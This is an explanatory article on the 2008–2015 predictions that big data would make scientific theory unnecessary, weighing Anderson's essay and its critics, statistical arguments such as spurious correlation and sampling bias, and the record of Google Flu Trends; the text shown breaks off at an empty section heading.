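# Predictions from 2008 to 2015 that data would replace scientific theory, and how they turned out

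## What was predicted between 2008 and 2015

Between 2008 and 2015, some writers predicted that very large data sets would change how science works, and the boldest said that science would no longer need theories. The best-known statement of this idea is *The End of Theory* (2008), an essay in the American technology magazine *Wired* by Chris Anderson, then its editor in chief. Computer scientists, economists and a bestselling book made related claims in the following years, most of them much more modest. Anderson's critics also made predictions.

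A jump in the amount of data that computers could store and process prompted these predictions. In the WNYC Studios radio interview *Search and Destroy*, Anderson said that the Library of Congress amounted to a couple of terabytes and that Google was processing a petabyte (a thousand terabytes) every 72 minutes.

### Theories, models and causes

A theory here means a general account of how something works, from which one can derive what will happen in cases nobody has observed yet. The physicist Sean Carroll, in *What Good is a Theory?* (2008), answered Anderson with the standard example. Early in the 17th century, Johannes Kepler found three regularities in Tycho Brahe's records of the planets, one of them that planets move in ellipses. Later in the century, Isaac Newton proposed laws of motion and gravitation from which anyone could derive Kepler's regularities. Newton's laws apply beyond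 planets, to falling apples and to the paths of spacecraft, which did not exist when he wrote.

A model is narrower than a theory. It is a simplified description, usually mathematical, that gives answers about a particular situation. Some models come from a theory and others mostly from data. If a coin lands heads 513 times in 1,000 tosses, "a 51.3 percent chance of heads" is a model of the coin. Peter Norvig, then Google's research director, gives this example in *All we want are the facts, ma'am* and adds that even this model rests on assumptions, such as that the future will resemble the past. A hypothesis is a single statement that an observation could show to be false.

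Two things correlate when they tend to rise and fall together. One causes the other if changing the first would change the second. Princeton CITP's *The End of Theory?*, a blog post that appeared three days after Anderson's essay, gives an example of the difference. Suppose people who eat spinach have stronger muscles. Spinach may build muscle, or some illness may both weaken people and put them off spinach, in which case eating more of it would not make them stronger. Statisticians call the second case confounding, which means that a hidden common cause makes two things correlate although neither causes the other.

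Some of the disagreement comes from loose use of terms. Bryant's *In the realm of Big Data* criticizes Anderson's essay for a common misunderstanding of "model", "theory" and "scientific method". The criticism is fair. Anderson wrote that companies like Google "don't have to settle for models at all", but Google scored web pages with a formula based on their links, which is a model in the ordinary sense, even though Google had no theory of why people link to pages.

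### Umbrellas and rain dances

*Prediction Policy Problems* (Kleinberg, Ludwig and colleagues, 2015) distinguished decisions that require knowledge of causes from those that require only a good prediction. In its example, a policymaker facing a drought must decide whether to pay for a rain dance, and so needs to know whether dances cause rain. Another policymaker, who sees clouds and must decide whether to take an umbrella to work, needs only a good forecast.

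The same point in symbols: let $Y$ be the outcome (rain), $X_0$ the thing the policymaker controls, and $\pi(X_0, Y)$ the payoff. The effect of a small change in $X_0$ on the payoff is

$$\frac{d\pi}{dX_0} = \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X_0}(Y) + \frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\,\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X_0}.$$

The term before the plus sign is the direct value of the action. It depends on $Y$, since an umbrella is worth carrying only if it rains, so deciding whether to carry one requires predicting $Y$. The factor $\partial Y/\partial X_0$ is the effect of the action on the outcome, and estimating it requires causal knowledge. Umbrellas do not change the weather, so this factor is zero for them and the decision requires only a prediction. A rain dance has no value apart from the rain it might bring, so its direct term is zero and the decision depends on whether the dance causes rain.

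Their example is surgery to replace worn hips and knees, which about 500,000 patients a year receive through Medicare, the US public insurance for older people. Recovery takes months, so the operation is wasted on someone who dies soon afterwards. Kleinberg and colleagues took 98,090 patients who had the surgery in 2010, of whom 4.2 percent died between one and twelve months later. They fitted a model to two thirds of them, using 3,305 variables from earlier insurance claims, and tested it on the remaining 32,695, the held-out data, which were not used to build the model. Among the tenth of held-out patients whom the model rated most at risk, 24 percent died in that period. They estimated by simulation that giving those operations to other eligible patients would avert 10,512 futile procedures a year but would delay surgery for 38,533 high-risk patients who would have lived.

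The forecast is useful even if no one knows why these patients died. But the calculation relies on causal knowledge doctors already had, that the surgery relieves pain in people who survive.

The two aims also call for different statistical methods. Suppose a study estimates the effect of one variable as 1 ± 0.001 and of another as 4 ± 10. A researcher who wants to know the second effect has to report the 4 with its wide margin of error. A forecaster does better to shrink it towards zero, because such a noisy estimate will make the forecasts less accurate. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore warn that machine-learning methods, which are tuned for prediction, give few guarantees about the sizes of individual effects in the model.

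### Anderson's essay

Anderson began with the statistician George Box's remark that all models are wrong but some are useful. He argued that scientists had accepted wrong models because they had nothing better, and that Google had now found something better. In his account, Google came to dominate advertising with applied mathematics and no knowledge of the trade's culture. It ranked web pages by the statistics of incoming links, without asking why one page was better than another. Its software translated without "knowing" any language, and with equal data could translate Klingon into Farsi as easily as French into German.

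Anderson then turned to science. Scientists learn to distrust a correlation until they understand the mechanism behind it, but Anderson thought very large data sets made this caution unnecessary: "Correlation is enough." Anderson argued that Newton's physics had proved wrong at the scale of atoms, that quantum mechanics was one more model and no doubt flawed too, and that physicists had since drifted into speculation they could not afford to test. Biology was going the same way, in Anderson's view, because each discovery about how genes and proteins interact made the schoolbook account of dominant and recessive genes look cruder. Anderson's best practical example was Craig Venter's sequencing of DNA from the ocean and the air, which found thousands of unknown species, though Venter could say almost nothing else about them.

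This view has a serious argument behind it. Every theory has failed somewhere, and scientists keep using theories because they work well enough. If usefulness is the standard, a pattern that predicts equally well also meets it, and anyone who insists on a mechanism should explain what it adds. In a field where scientists may never work out the full mechanism, waiting for it delays useful predictions.

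But Anderson's examples support a weaker conclusion than the one he drew. Ranking pages and translating sentences require only prediction. Whether an advertisement made anybody buy something is a question of cause and effect, which Anderson did not raise. His physics example counts against his argument, since by his own account physicists turned to speculation because they lacked data. His closing example of where science was heading was a cluster of 1,600 processors that the US National Science Foundation was opening to researchers. It would run simulations of the brain, which are themselves models.

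### A quotation that Norvig disowned

Anderson also attributed to Norvig the line "All models are wrong, and increasingly you can succeed without them." Norvig denies having said it and calls it silly. Before publication, *Wired*'s fact-checkers had asked about a different wording, and Norvig had replied that the talk in question quoted Box's original sentence. Norvig says the talk's point was that a computer might quickly learn a model from data where a person would labour to derive one. All the talk's examples used models. Norvig's spelling corrector, for instance, assumes that small typing errors are more likely than large ones. Norvig reports asking Anderson about the essay at Google later that summer and being told, "I was going for a reaction."

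That is the recollection of one man with a grievance, but it fits how the magazine presented the essay. The cover line announced the end of science, as quoted two days after the essay came out in *The End of Science?* (Rusbridge, 2008). The website Edge reprinted the essay a week later with the subtitle changed to a question.

If Norvig's account is right, the essay is poor evidence of what Anderson believed and should not be scored as his sincere forecast. Its failure, if it failed, also should not count heavily against forecasters who meant what they wrote, since a writer who wants a reaction picks the most extreme version of an idea. The claim still deserves a test because other people took it up. One early reader, in The Scholarly Kitchen's *Will Data Beat Hypotheses* (2008), thought Anderson "probably correct" that induction by computer would let scientists discover things reliably in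 vast data sets, and expected biology to be next. Critics writing in *The reanimation of pseudoscience in machine learning and its ethical repercussions* (2024) still described the ideal of a science free from theory as "rampant" in data-driven research.

### The more careful versions

Jim Gray, a database researcher at Microsoft and Turing Award winner, had proposed a more moderate version of the idea before Anderson did. He presented it to a board of the US National Research Council in January 2007, and the talk opens *The Fourth Paradigm* (2009), a collection that Tony Hey, Stewart Tansley and Kristin Tolle edited at Microsoft Research. Gray described science as moving from description of nature to theory, then to computer simulation in the last few decades, and then to a fourth stage in which scientists explore stored data from instruments and simulations. This stage would "unify theory,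 experiment, and simulation".

Gray spent most of the talk complaining about bad software. He wanted tools to capture, clean and search data, and insisted that data must come with a description of what they contain, because with files alone "you can't even use the concept of a galaxy". Anderson told readers to forget taxonomy and ontology, the sorting of things into kinds, but Gray thought people had to agree on the kinds before they could do anything else. One of Gray's examples of searching big data was the hunt for the Higgs particle at the Large Hadron Collider, where physicists already had a good idea of how its decay would look.

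In the same year, *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data*, by Halevy, Norvig and Pereira of Google, made a stronger but narrower claim, about language. They compared the Brown Corpus, a million words of English checked by human editors, with a trillion-word collection that Google had released in 2006, full of spelling mistakes and broken sentences. The larger collection was more useful despite its errors. In their experience, a simple model built on a lot of text always beat a more elaborate one built on less. They also described a threshold effect in a program that fills holes in photographs with pieces of other photographs. The same algorithm gave poor results with thousands of pictures to draw on and quite good results with millions.

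"The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Data" (2009) attributed the success of machine translation and speech transcription to the huge number of worked examples people leave behind by doing both every day. Later enthusiasts tended to leave out this condition. Where no such record existed, experts had to label the data by hand, which was slow and expensive. The paper did not predict that theory would vanish, but proposed that people who study language accept complicated theories instead of hoping for elegant ones.

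*Big Data* (2013), by Viktor Mayer-Schönberger, a professor of internet governance at Oxford, and Kenneth Cukier, the data editor of *The Economist*, probably brought these predictions to their widest audience. In the sentence that people quoted, they write that society must shed "some of its obsession for causality" and settle for "not knowing why but only what". The word "some" limits the claim, and they limit it again in *The Rise of Big Data* (2013), an article they adapted from the book, where correlations will do "in many instances" and knowing what without why is "often" good enough. They grant that causes are worth knowing, and they admit that Google's system for tracking flu from searches had probably overestimated cases the previous winter.

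One of Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger's cases is New York's effort to find illegally subdivided buildings, which are prone to fire. The city received 25,000 overcrowding complaints a year and had 200 inspectors. Analysts combined records on 900,000 buildings from 19 agencies and looked for factors that correlated with past fires. Unexpectedly, buildings with permits for exterior brickwork had fewer severe fires. Inspectors who followed the resulting ranking issued orders to vacate on 70 percent of visits, up from 13 percent. This was a large gain in prediction, but Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger gave no figure showing whether the city then had fewer fires, which is a causal question.

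Mayer-Schönberger softened his position a little further the next year in an interview with Chan (2014), *Viktor Mayer-Schonberger on Big Data's Role in Society and Culture*. "The quest for causality isn't dead," he said, and described correlation as a first step that helps researchers choose which causal questions to pursue.

### Three claims of different strength

These writers were making at least three separate predictions:

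- The **replacement claim** is that with enough data, science no longer needs theories, hypotheses or causes.
- The **prediction claim** is that correlations in large data are enough to predict well, whether or not anyone knows why.
- The **search claim** is that looking through everything without a hypothesis finds more than testing favoured ideas.

The replacement claim includes the other two and adds that nothing else is necessary. Bad predictions from large data therefore count against it, but good predictions don't settle it, because they may still have depended on a theory. Supporters and critics both tended to miss this. For example, a good translation program supports the claim made by Halevy and colleagues but gives very little support to Anderson's.

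Hardly anyone said when data would replace theory. Anderson wrote that the new way of thinking was "poised to go mainstream". He said on the radio that Google would process a petabyte every half hour within a year, but that was a forecast about the volume of data. The nearest thing to a dated forecast about scientific method came just after this period, around 2016. In *Data‐Drive Discovery*, Ding and Stirling expected that reading the literature by hand to form a hypothesis would be obsolete "within just a year or two".

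| Source | Prediction | Claim | Date or test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anderson | Science can advance without coherent models or mechanisms | Replacement | None |
| Anderson | Algorithms will find patterns "where science cannot" | Search | None |
| The Scholarly Kitchen | Biology is next to gain from induction by computer | Prediction and search | None |
| *The Fourth Paradigm* (Gray) | Exploring stored data will join theory, experiment and simulation | A mild search claim | "Several years" for one set of laboratory tools |
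| Halevy and colleagues | In language tasks, more data beat cleverer models | Prediction | No date, but any language task can serve as a test |
| Cukier and Mayer-Schönberger | Correlations will often do in place of causes | Prediction, some search | None |
| Kleinberg and colleagues | Many policy decisions need only a forecast | Prediction | Held-out patients |
| Ding and Stirling | Software will generate hypotheses from papers and data | Search | A year or two |

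Failures so far cannot refute a prediction that has no date, because its author can always answer that the data are not yet big enough. We can still name evidence that would bear on each claim. The prediction claim can be tested by whether a method does well on data that were not used to build it, beats a baseline (a deliberately simple method used for comparison), and keeps working when the world or the way of measuring it changes. The search claim can be tested by counting how many findings from each approach hold up when others check them. The replacement claim is the hardest to pin down, but a fair test is whether the fields with the most data have managed to drop their theories.

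### What the critics predicted in return

The Princeton CITP post made the boldest counter-forecast, that more data would make the scientific method more necessary and that the coming age would be "the greatest era ever for theory, and for experiment". Like Anderson's essay, it set no deadline and gave no obvious measure for judging whether the forecast came true.

Other replies are easier to check. In *Wired's theory*, a statistician warned that blind reliance on powerful algorithms was "certain to lead to trouble", because the number of false patterns grows with the size of the data. The statistician added that a human would always have to judge the result. If so, large systems that rely on correlation should fail publicly. *The End of Theory* (2008), a June blog post that shared Anderson's title, predicted that without well-chosen constraints from scientific theories, heavy computation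 would merely memorise the data. This can be tested, because a model that has memorised its data fails on held-out cases.

Norvig's forecast fell between the two camps. He wrote that theory was "expanding into new forms", and expected that in biology and the social sciences these would be complex models estimated from a lot of data, which their makers might not fully understand. Carroll's reply is hard to score as right or wrong, because no number of successful predictions could disprove his claim that the purpose of science is understanding. He conceded that for some messy phenomena no simple model may be within reach. *Defining the Scientific method*, a 2009 editorial in Nature Methods, considered whether lists of parts and correlations count as science without a model of how the parts work. Its answer, by the usual definition of the scientific method, was "a qualified no", though it added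 that not everyone would agree.

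## Mathematical and philosophical arguments that data need theory

Some of Anderson's critics tried to prove that data need theory, however large the data set or fast the computer. They drew on pure mathematics, survey statistics, philosophy and physics, and several proved less than they set out to.

### Accidental matches

Anyone who compares enough series of numbers will find some that match by chance, and the expected number of such matches can be calculated. Succi and Coveney's *Big Data: the End of the Scientific Method?* (2018) gives the example of the rate at which people drown by falling into swimming pools, which closely follows the number of Nicolas Cage films.

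Suppose a researcher has 100 measurements of one quantity and compares them with a million other series of 100 numbers each, all pure noise. The usual measure of correlation, $r$, runs from −1 (perfect opposition) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (perfect agreement). Two unrelated series of this length typically give an $r$ within about 0.1 of zero, so 0.4 looks impressive. To find how often chance produces it, statisticians convert $r$ into

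$$t = r\sqrt{\frac{n-2}{1-r^2}} = 0.4 \times \sqrt{\frac{98}{0.84}} \approx 4.32.$$

When the numbers are independent draws from a bell curve, a $t$ this far from zero turns up about 37 times in a million, so the researcher should expect about 37 unrelated series to pass. If the million also included ten series with a genuine link strong enough to pass, nearly four out of five of the series that passed would still be unrelated to the quantity. Real series often drift up or down over the years, and drifting series match each other far more often than independent draws do.

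The researcher could make things worse by combining the 37. If the researcher flips the sign of the series that correlate negatively with the quantity and then averages all 37, the average will have a correlation of about 0.94 with the original 100 measurements, because the noise in the separate series largely cancels while the accidental agreement remains. On the next 100 measurements the correlation will be about zero. Statisticians call this overfitting, which means that a model fits the accidents of one data set and fails on new cases. The risk grows with the number of adjustable numbers, or parameters, in the model. Succi and Coveney retell a 1952 conversation in which Freeman Dyson told Enrico Fermi that he had used four parameters. Fermi replied that John von Neumann used to say "with four parameters, I can fit an elephant".

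Calude and Longo (2016), in *The Deluge of Spurious Correlations in Big Data*, tried to prove the more general claim that any large enough database must contain patterns, whatever it records. They used Ramsey theory, the branch of mathematics that studies how large a collection must be before some order in it becomes unavoidable. At a party of six, for instance, there are always three people who all know one another or three who are all strangers. Any guest must either know at least three of the other five or be a stranger to at least three. If the guest knows three, then either two of those three know each other and form a trio of acquaintances with the guest, or the three are mutual strangers. The same argument, with acquaintances and strangers swapped, covers the other case.

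Every nine-digit string of 0s and 1s contains three equal digits at equal spacing. The eight-digit string 01100110 has no such trio, but adding either a 0 or a 1 to the end creates one. Longer patterns of this kind also become unavoidable once there is enough data, even if the digits come from coin tosses. Calude and Longo define a correlation as spurious if it appears in a randomly generated database. Because almost all long strings are random, in the technical sense that no program much shorter than the string can produce it, they conclude that the overwhelming majority of correlations in very large databases are spurious.

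That conclusion also requires real databases to resemble strings drawn at random from all possible strings, and they do not. By Calude and Longo's own calculation, the chance that a random string of 2,048 binary digits can be compressed by 13.6 percent is less than one in $10^{82}$. Yet 13.6 percent is the average reduction they quote for good compression software. Ordinary files can be compressed because they contain real regularities, as do the records of telescopes and hospitals. The patterns can also be trivial. The conjectured bound that Calude and Longo cite guarantees only that a petabyte contains seven equal digits at equal spacing.

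Chance matches are also easy to guard against. If the researcher collects 100 new measurements of the quantity and of the 37 series, the chance that even one series reaches 0.4 again in the same direction is below one in a thousand. Longer series also help, since with 1,000 measurements instead of 100, the best of a million accidental matches would typically have an $r$ of only about 0.15. Neither remedy requires a theory of the subject. Accidental matches are therefore an argument against trusting a correlation because the database is big, but not against a forecaster who checks it on held-out data. Calude and Longo themselves say they object only to letting data mining replace the rest of science. They argue separately that complicated systems almost never return close to a past state, a point that bears on weather forecasting.

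### Size does not cure bias

A second batch of data is no protection if both batches leave out the same people. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, worked out exactly how much damage this does when someone uses a data set to estimate an average for a whole population. Let $f$ be the share of the population in the data set and $\sigma$ the spread (the standard deviation) of the quantity across the population. Let $\rho$, which Meng calls the data defect correlation, be the correlation between a person's value and whether that person is in the data. Then

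$$\text{sample average} - \text{population average} = \rho \times \sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}} \times \sigma.$$

To prove the formula above, let $R$ equal 1 for each person in the data and 0 for everyone else. The error equals the covariance of $R$ with the quantity, divided by $f$, the average of $R$. That covariance is the correlation $\rho$ times the spreads of the two variables. The spread of the quantity is $\sigma$ and the spread of $R$ is $\sqrt{f(1-f)}$, so the error is $\rho\sigma\sqrt{f(1-f)}/f$. Meng's only assumption about the world is that the recorded answers are true.

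Meng's example is the US presidential election of 2016. By a rough guess, all the polls of the final weeks together reached up to 1 percent of the 231,557,000 eligible voters, or 2,315,570 people. Suppose that the race is tied, and that 0.95 percent of Donald Trump's supporters answer the pollsters against 1.05 percent of everyone else. This small difference in willingness makes $\rho$ about −0.005, close to the figure Meng estimated from a large election survey that year. Since $\sigma$ is 0.5 for a tied vote, the size of the error is

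$$0.005 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.99}{0.01}} \times 0.5 \approx 0.025,$$

and the polls put Trump at 47.5 percent instead of 50. A random sample of $n$ people has a typical error of $0.5/\sqrt{n}$, which comes to 0.025 when $n$ is about 400. So the 2.3 million answers are worth about 400 from people chosen at random. An analyst who mistook them for a random sample would report a margin of error below 0.07 percentage points, when the honest figure is about 5. Meng calls this the Big Data Paradox: "The bigger the data, the surer we fool ourselves."

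Size does help, but the benefit depends on the share of the population covered, not the number of people. With the same $\rho$, data on half the voters would be as accurate as a random sample of 40,000 people, and data on 80 percent would be as accurate as a random sample of 160,000. Meng compares a 1 percent survey in which 60 percent respond with administrative records that cover 80 percent of the population. The records are more accurate unless their $\rho$ is more than about 26 times the survey's.

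The COVID-19 vaccination campaign offered a rare chance to check the accuracy of large surveys, because the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) counted the doses. In *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake*, Bradley, Kuriwaki, Meng and colleagues compared three online surveys of American adults from January to May 2021. One recruited through Facebook and received about 250,000 responses a week. In April it was about as accurate as a random sample of fewer than 10 people, and by May it overstated the share of adults with a first dose by 17 percentage points. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses every two weeks overstated it by 14. The polling firm Ipsos surveyed only about 1,000 people at a time, but it had recruited its panel by post from a random list of addresses and gave tablets to members who had no internet at home. Its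 error in mid-May was about 4 points, and the CDC figure fell within its margin of error in 10 of 11 rounds.

The CDC's count was also imperfect, but a 5 percent error in it would only change the 17-point gap to between 14 and 20 points. The Facebook survey's estimate was too high partly because it had too many graduates and white respondents and did not correct for either. This cannot fully explain the error, because the Census Bureau corrected for education and race and its estimate was still more than ten points too high. The errors also grew from a few points in January, so Bradley and colleagues could not recover an accurate trend from the surveys either.

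This is the most damaging of the mathematical arguments, because testing on held-out data, the remedy for accidental matches, does not help. Held-out answers from Facebook users have the same bias as the rest. But Meng's formula covers averages over a population, and he left predictions about individuals to a sequel. A program that corrects the spelling of search engine users has to work only for those users. Analysts need outside information to estimate $\rho$, because the data set does not include the people it missed. That information need not be a theory. In the vaccine case it was more data, from an official count and a small, careful sample.

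### No free lunch

No data set contains future cases. David Hume pointed out in the 18th century that no number of past sunrises makes it certain that the sun will rise tomorrow. David Wolpert's no free lunch theorems of 1996 are a related mathematical result.

Wolpert proved that if all possible worlds are equally likely, no learning method does better than another, on average, on cases it has not seen. Suppose there are ten cases, each with the answer yes or no, and a learner has seen eight of them. The other two can turn out in four ways. If all four are equally likely, any method of guessing will get one of the two right on average, whether or not it uses the eight known answers.

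Andrews (2025) uses these theorems in *The Immortal Science of ML* to argue that machine learning (ML), in which a program adjusts itself to fit examples, cannot work from data alone. Whoever builds the program has to assume something, if only by choosing which family of formulas it will search. This is correct, and it refutes the claim that data are enough without any assumptions at all.

The no-free-lunch theorems refute little beyond the claim that data can yield predictions without any assumptions. They treat all possible worlds as equally likely, which amounts to assuming that there are no regularities to learn, and nobody has reason to think our world is like that. The theorems stop applying under an assumption as weak as "similar cases usually have similar outcomes", which is not a theory of proteins or prices. They also give theories no advantage over data. Averaged over all possible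 worlds, an astronomer using Newton's laws would predict whether there will be an eclipse next month no better than a coin toss.

### Concepts inside the data

Philosophers of science also argue that theory shapes data before anyone fits a model. They call data theory-laden because someone had to decide what to measure, what to leave out, how often to measure and at what magnification. Physicists, for example, cool their instruments because they already understand how heat disturbs a measurement. The philosopher Sabina Leonelli, whose work Andrews summarises, concludes that scientists' existing concepts always shape their data to some degree.

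Andrews calls the wish to do science without theory the "theory-free ideal", and argues that it leads to bad science. One of two case studies is a success, AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's program for predicting the shapes of proteins. Its builders used biological knowledge throughout. For example, they gave it comparisons between related proteins, and during training they penalised predictions that broke the geometry of chemical bonds. The other case is a failure. Biologists who measure the activity of thousands of genes in single cells often compress the results into a flat, coloured map and use it to identify groups of cells. When Tara Chari and Lior Pachter tested the technique in 2021 on a shape they already knew, the map hid the shape and showed groups that did not exist.

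Two chosen cases cannot establish a rule. Chari and Pachter also exposed the failure by testing the method on a problem with a known answer, not by applying a theory of genes. The argument also depends on a broad meaning of "theory", because Andrews counts any knowledge of the subject and any way of conceiving it. Anderson was clearly wrong in that sense, as Gray's remark about galaxies had already implied, but deciding to record patients' blood pressure is not a theory like Newton's.

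Termine, Ratti and Facchini (2024), in *Machine Learning and Theory-Ladenness*, separate building a model from using it. They start from a standard model of epidemics, which divides a population of $N$ people into $S$ who can still catch the disease, $I$ who are infected, and the rest, who have recovered or died. The number of infected people changes at the rate

$$\frac{dI}{dt} = \beta\,\frac{S}{N}\,I - \gamma I,$$

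where $\beta$ sets how fast the infection spreads and $\gamma$ how fast people recover or die. Data supply only the values of $\beta$ and $\gamma$. The form of the model comes from what scientists believe about infection and immunity, including the assumption that nobody catches the disease twice.

Someone who builds a machine-learning model does not need to write such an equation. They choose a general type of formula to suit the format of the data, such as images or tables, and a computer adjusts the formula's numbers to reduce the prediction error. The same procedure can be used for cancer risk and for incomes. Termine and colleagues call such steps "theory-indifferent" because knowledge of the subject may help but is not required. Scientists still need that knowledge afterwards to interpret the model and decide what to do with it. The philosopher Wolfgang Pietsch made a similar distinction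 in 2015, arguing that researchers need theory to frame the question and choose relevant variables, but do not need a hypothesis about how those variables are connected.

The comparison with the epidemic model is good evidence that reasoning from data can depend on theory to varying degrees, which Andrews denies. If so, the useful question is how well predictions based on weak assumptions work in a given field, and philosophical argument cannot settle that.

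### Complex systems

Succi and Coveney, a physicist and a chemist, focus their argument on complex systems such as turbulent air, financial markets and living bodies, in which many parts affect one another. Coveney had already argued in 2016, with Edward Dougherty and Roger Highfield, that turning quick successes with big data into scientific insight takes far longer than achieving them.

Confidence in big data rests partly on the rule that the error in an average shrinks as $1/\sqrt{N}$, so four times as much data halves the error. The rule holds when measurements do not influence one another and extreme values are rare. In turbulent air, each gust changes the next, and extremes are common. Succi and Coveney illustrate the effect of extremes with the Lorentz curve, which resembles a bell curve in the middle but falls more slowly at the sides. If human heights followed it, with a centre at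 1.75 metres and a width of 10 centimetres, about 3 percent of people would be taller than 2.75 metres. For quantities that depend mainly on the extremes, they estimate that halving the error can take 256 times as much data.

A confident average from such a system is unreliable. For the Lorentz curve, however, a better statistic can solve a problem that more data cannot. The average never settles down however much data one collects, but the median, or middle value, settles at the usual $1/\sqrt{N}$ rate. A theory helps with rare extremes only where one exists.

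Succi and Coveney also doubt that machine learning can cope with complex systems. A learning program looks for the settings that give the smallest error. They argue that in a complex system the error may vary so jaggedly with the settings that slight inaccuracies in the data lead to settings that fail on new cases. They make an exception for problems where many different settings work about equally well, and suspect, "without proof", that this explains most of the field's successes. This exception greatly weakens their argument, because they give no way to tell in advance which problems it covers. In 2018 they named protein folding and weather forecasting as problems that remained very hard to model. Within three years AlphaFold 2 was predicting protein shapes at or near the accuracy of laboratory experiments, which counts against the idea that complexity puts a problem beyond learning from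 examples. It also fits their forecast that progress would come from a blend of data and theory.

Their least supported claim is that too much data is as bad as none. They compare information to an animal population that stops growing when food runs out, and offer the general rule as speculation. Diminishing returns from extra data would be a reason to collect less, but they would not prove that science needs theory.

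### Which predictions these arguments reach

The no free lunch theorems and the theory-ladenness of data refute the replacement claim only in its literal form. They do not refute a looser version, in which weak, general assumptions and a great deal of data replace a detailed theory. They also do not refute the prediction claim, because people can forecast from correlations while accepting that they make some assumptions.

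Accidental matches and biased samples can also undermine the claims about prediction and search, but forecasters can check for accidental matches by testing on held-out cases and for biased samples by comparing them with an outside benchmark. Neither check protects against changes in the world after the test. Complexity makes good prediction doubtful in some fields but doesn't rule it out in any. Whether correlations predict well enough in language, medicine or the weather therefore has to be judged by how the systems that relied on them performed.

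## Systems in use: Google Flu Trends and machine translation

Two Google products became prominent examples of the idea that correlations in very large datasets can replace theory. Google Flu Trends used people's searches to estimate how much flu there was in the United States. Mayer-Schönberger and Cukier opened *Big Data* with it, and Google closed it in 2015 after several seasons of large errors. Google Translate, one of Anderson's examples, is still running, and machine translation has improved greatly since he wrote. Both products bear on the prediction claim, and years of public use could expose failures that a test on held-out data cannot.

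### How Google Flu Trends chose its search terms

The CDC asks clinics across the United States what share of their patients each week have a flu-like illness, meaning a fever with a cough or sore throat. In 2008 its figures came out one to two weeks late, and engineers at Google wanted to estimate them within a day. *Detecting influenza epidemics using search engine query data* (Ginsberg, Mohebbi and colleagues, 2009) described a method that required no knowledge of flu.

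They counted how often people in each state had typed each of the 50 million most common searches, week by week from 2003, as a share of all searches there. Then they took one search term at a time and fitted a formula that linked it to the CDC's figures:

$$\ln\frac{I}{1-I} = \alpha\,\ln\frac{Q}{1-Q} + \varepsilon.$$

Here $I$ is the share of doctor visits that are for flu-like illness, $Q$ is the share of searches that use the term, $\alpha$ is a number estimated from the data and $\varepsilon$ is the error. The logarithms convert shares, which must lie between 0 and 1, into quantities that can take any value. Ginsberg and colleagues fitted the equation separately for each of 50 million terms in each of nine regions, which made 450 million fits. They ranked the terms by how closely each one's estimates matched weeks left out of the fitting, then combined the top-ranked terms. The combined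 estimates were best with 45 terms and became much worse when they added the 81st, "oscar nominations".

All 45 search terms concerned flu, related illnesses or their treatment, although nobody had told the program which searches were medical. Terms slightly lower on the list, such as those about high school basketball, matched the flu data only because the basketball and flu seasons coincide. The team fitted the final formula to 1,152 data points, covering 128 weeks in each of nine regions. For 42 later weeks that the team had kept aside, the formula's estimates had an average correlation of 0.97 with the CDC's figures. The team wrote that the system was not a replacement for ordinary surveillance, and warned that a panic among healthy people could inflate its estimates.

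### A summer pandemic and an exaggerated winter

In the spring of 2009 a new flu virus, H1N1 or "swine flu", reached the United States. Olson, Konty and colleagues (2013), in *Reassessing Google Flu Trends Data for Detection of Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza*, found that Google's model detected about 3 percent of the excess illness that the CDC's clinics reported in that first wave. At the peak in New York City, 14.3 percent of emergency department visits were for flu-like illness, while the model's estimate for the state was 1.4 percent.

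*Assessing Google Flu Trends Performance in the United States* (Cook, Conrad and colleagues, 2011), by researchers from Google and the CDC, found that people had changed what they searched for. Searches about complications, such as the misspelling "pnumonia", had supplied 42 percent of the original model's search volume, and people made far fewer of them during the pandemic than the old pattern implied. The outbreak also began in spring and summer, when people with flu may use different words. The correlation between the system's estimates and the CDC's figures fell from 0.91 in earlier years to 0.29 in the first wave. It recovered to 0.92 in the autumn wave, though the estimates were still too low, so the common claim that the system missed the pandemic is true only of the first wave.

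This is an example of distribution shift, in which the world or the way people measure it changes after a model is fitted, so old patterns no longer hold. The 42 held-out weeks could not have revealed the problem because they covered the same kind of seasonal flu as the data used to build the model.

In September 2009 Google replaced the model with one that used about 160 terms, only 11 of them from the original. The new model matched the first wave closely, but its builders had fitted it to data from that wave. Later it overestimated flu, the opposite of the original model's error. At the peak of the 2012–13 season it estimated that 10.6 percent of doctor visits were for flu-like illness, when the CDC's figure was 6.1 percent. *The Parable of Google Flu* (Lazer, Kennedy and colleagues, 2014) reported that the estimate was too high in 100 of the 108 weeks starting in August 2011.

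### Two explanations for the errors

Lazer and colleagues compared three ways of estimating the current week's flu by their mean absolute error, the average size of the miss, in percentage points of doctor visits. Google's estimates had an error of 0.486. A projection from older CDC figures and the time of year had an error of 0.311, and a formula combining the two had an error of 0.232.

They put part of the blame on "big data hubris", their name for the often unstated assumption that big data can substitute for ordinary data collection. With 50 million candidate terms and only 1,152 data points to match, some terms were likely to fit by accident (the overfitting described earlier) or because searches for them also peaked in winter. They describe the first version as "part flu detector, part winter detector". This explanation fits 2009 well but 2012–13 less well, because that flu season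 was an ordinary one. They also call the exclusion of terms like basketball ad hoc, although Ginsberg and colleagues describe a rule, which was to keep the number of terms that best fitted the left-out weeks. The system's builders had offered it as a supplement, so the charge of hubris fits its admirers better.

Lazer and colleagues' other explanation is that Google kept changing its search engine. Google reported in June 2011 that it had begun to suggest additional searches, and in February 2012 that it was returning possible diagnoses for searches on symptoms such as "fever". Either change could increase flu searches even when flu cases did not rise. Searches for flu treatments, and for how to tell flu from a cold, did rise and fall with the model's errors. The overestimates had begun more than a year before the alarming news coverage of winter 2012–13, which many people blamed for them.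 The evidence that these changes caused the errors is circumstantial, and outsiders could not rerun the model to check because Google never published the 45 search terms.

Lazer and colleagues thought the searches could still be useful. One week's error in Google's estimates helped to predict the next week's, so a simple correction could have removed much of it. In *Reappraising the utility of Google Flu Trends*, Kandula and Shaman (2019) tested this with the figures officials had at the time, because clinics report late and the CDC revises its first numbers for weeks. Even excluding 2012–13, Google's squared error was about 2.5 times that of the CDC's first numbers. But when they corrected Google's estimates with the previous three weeks of data from both sources, the error fell by 44 percent overall and by 80 percent in 2012–13. The corrected estimates were more accurate than the CDC's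 first numbers, and adding them improved forecasts up to four weeks ahead in all but two regions.

### A rule with one data point

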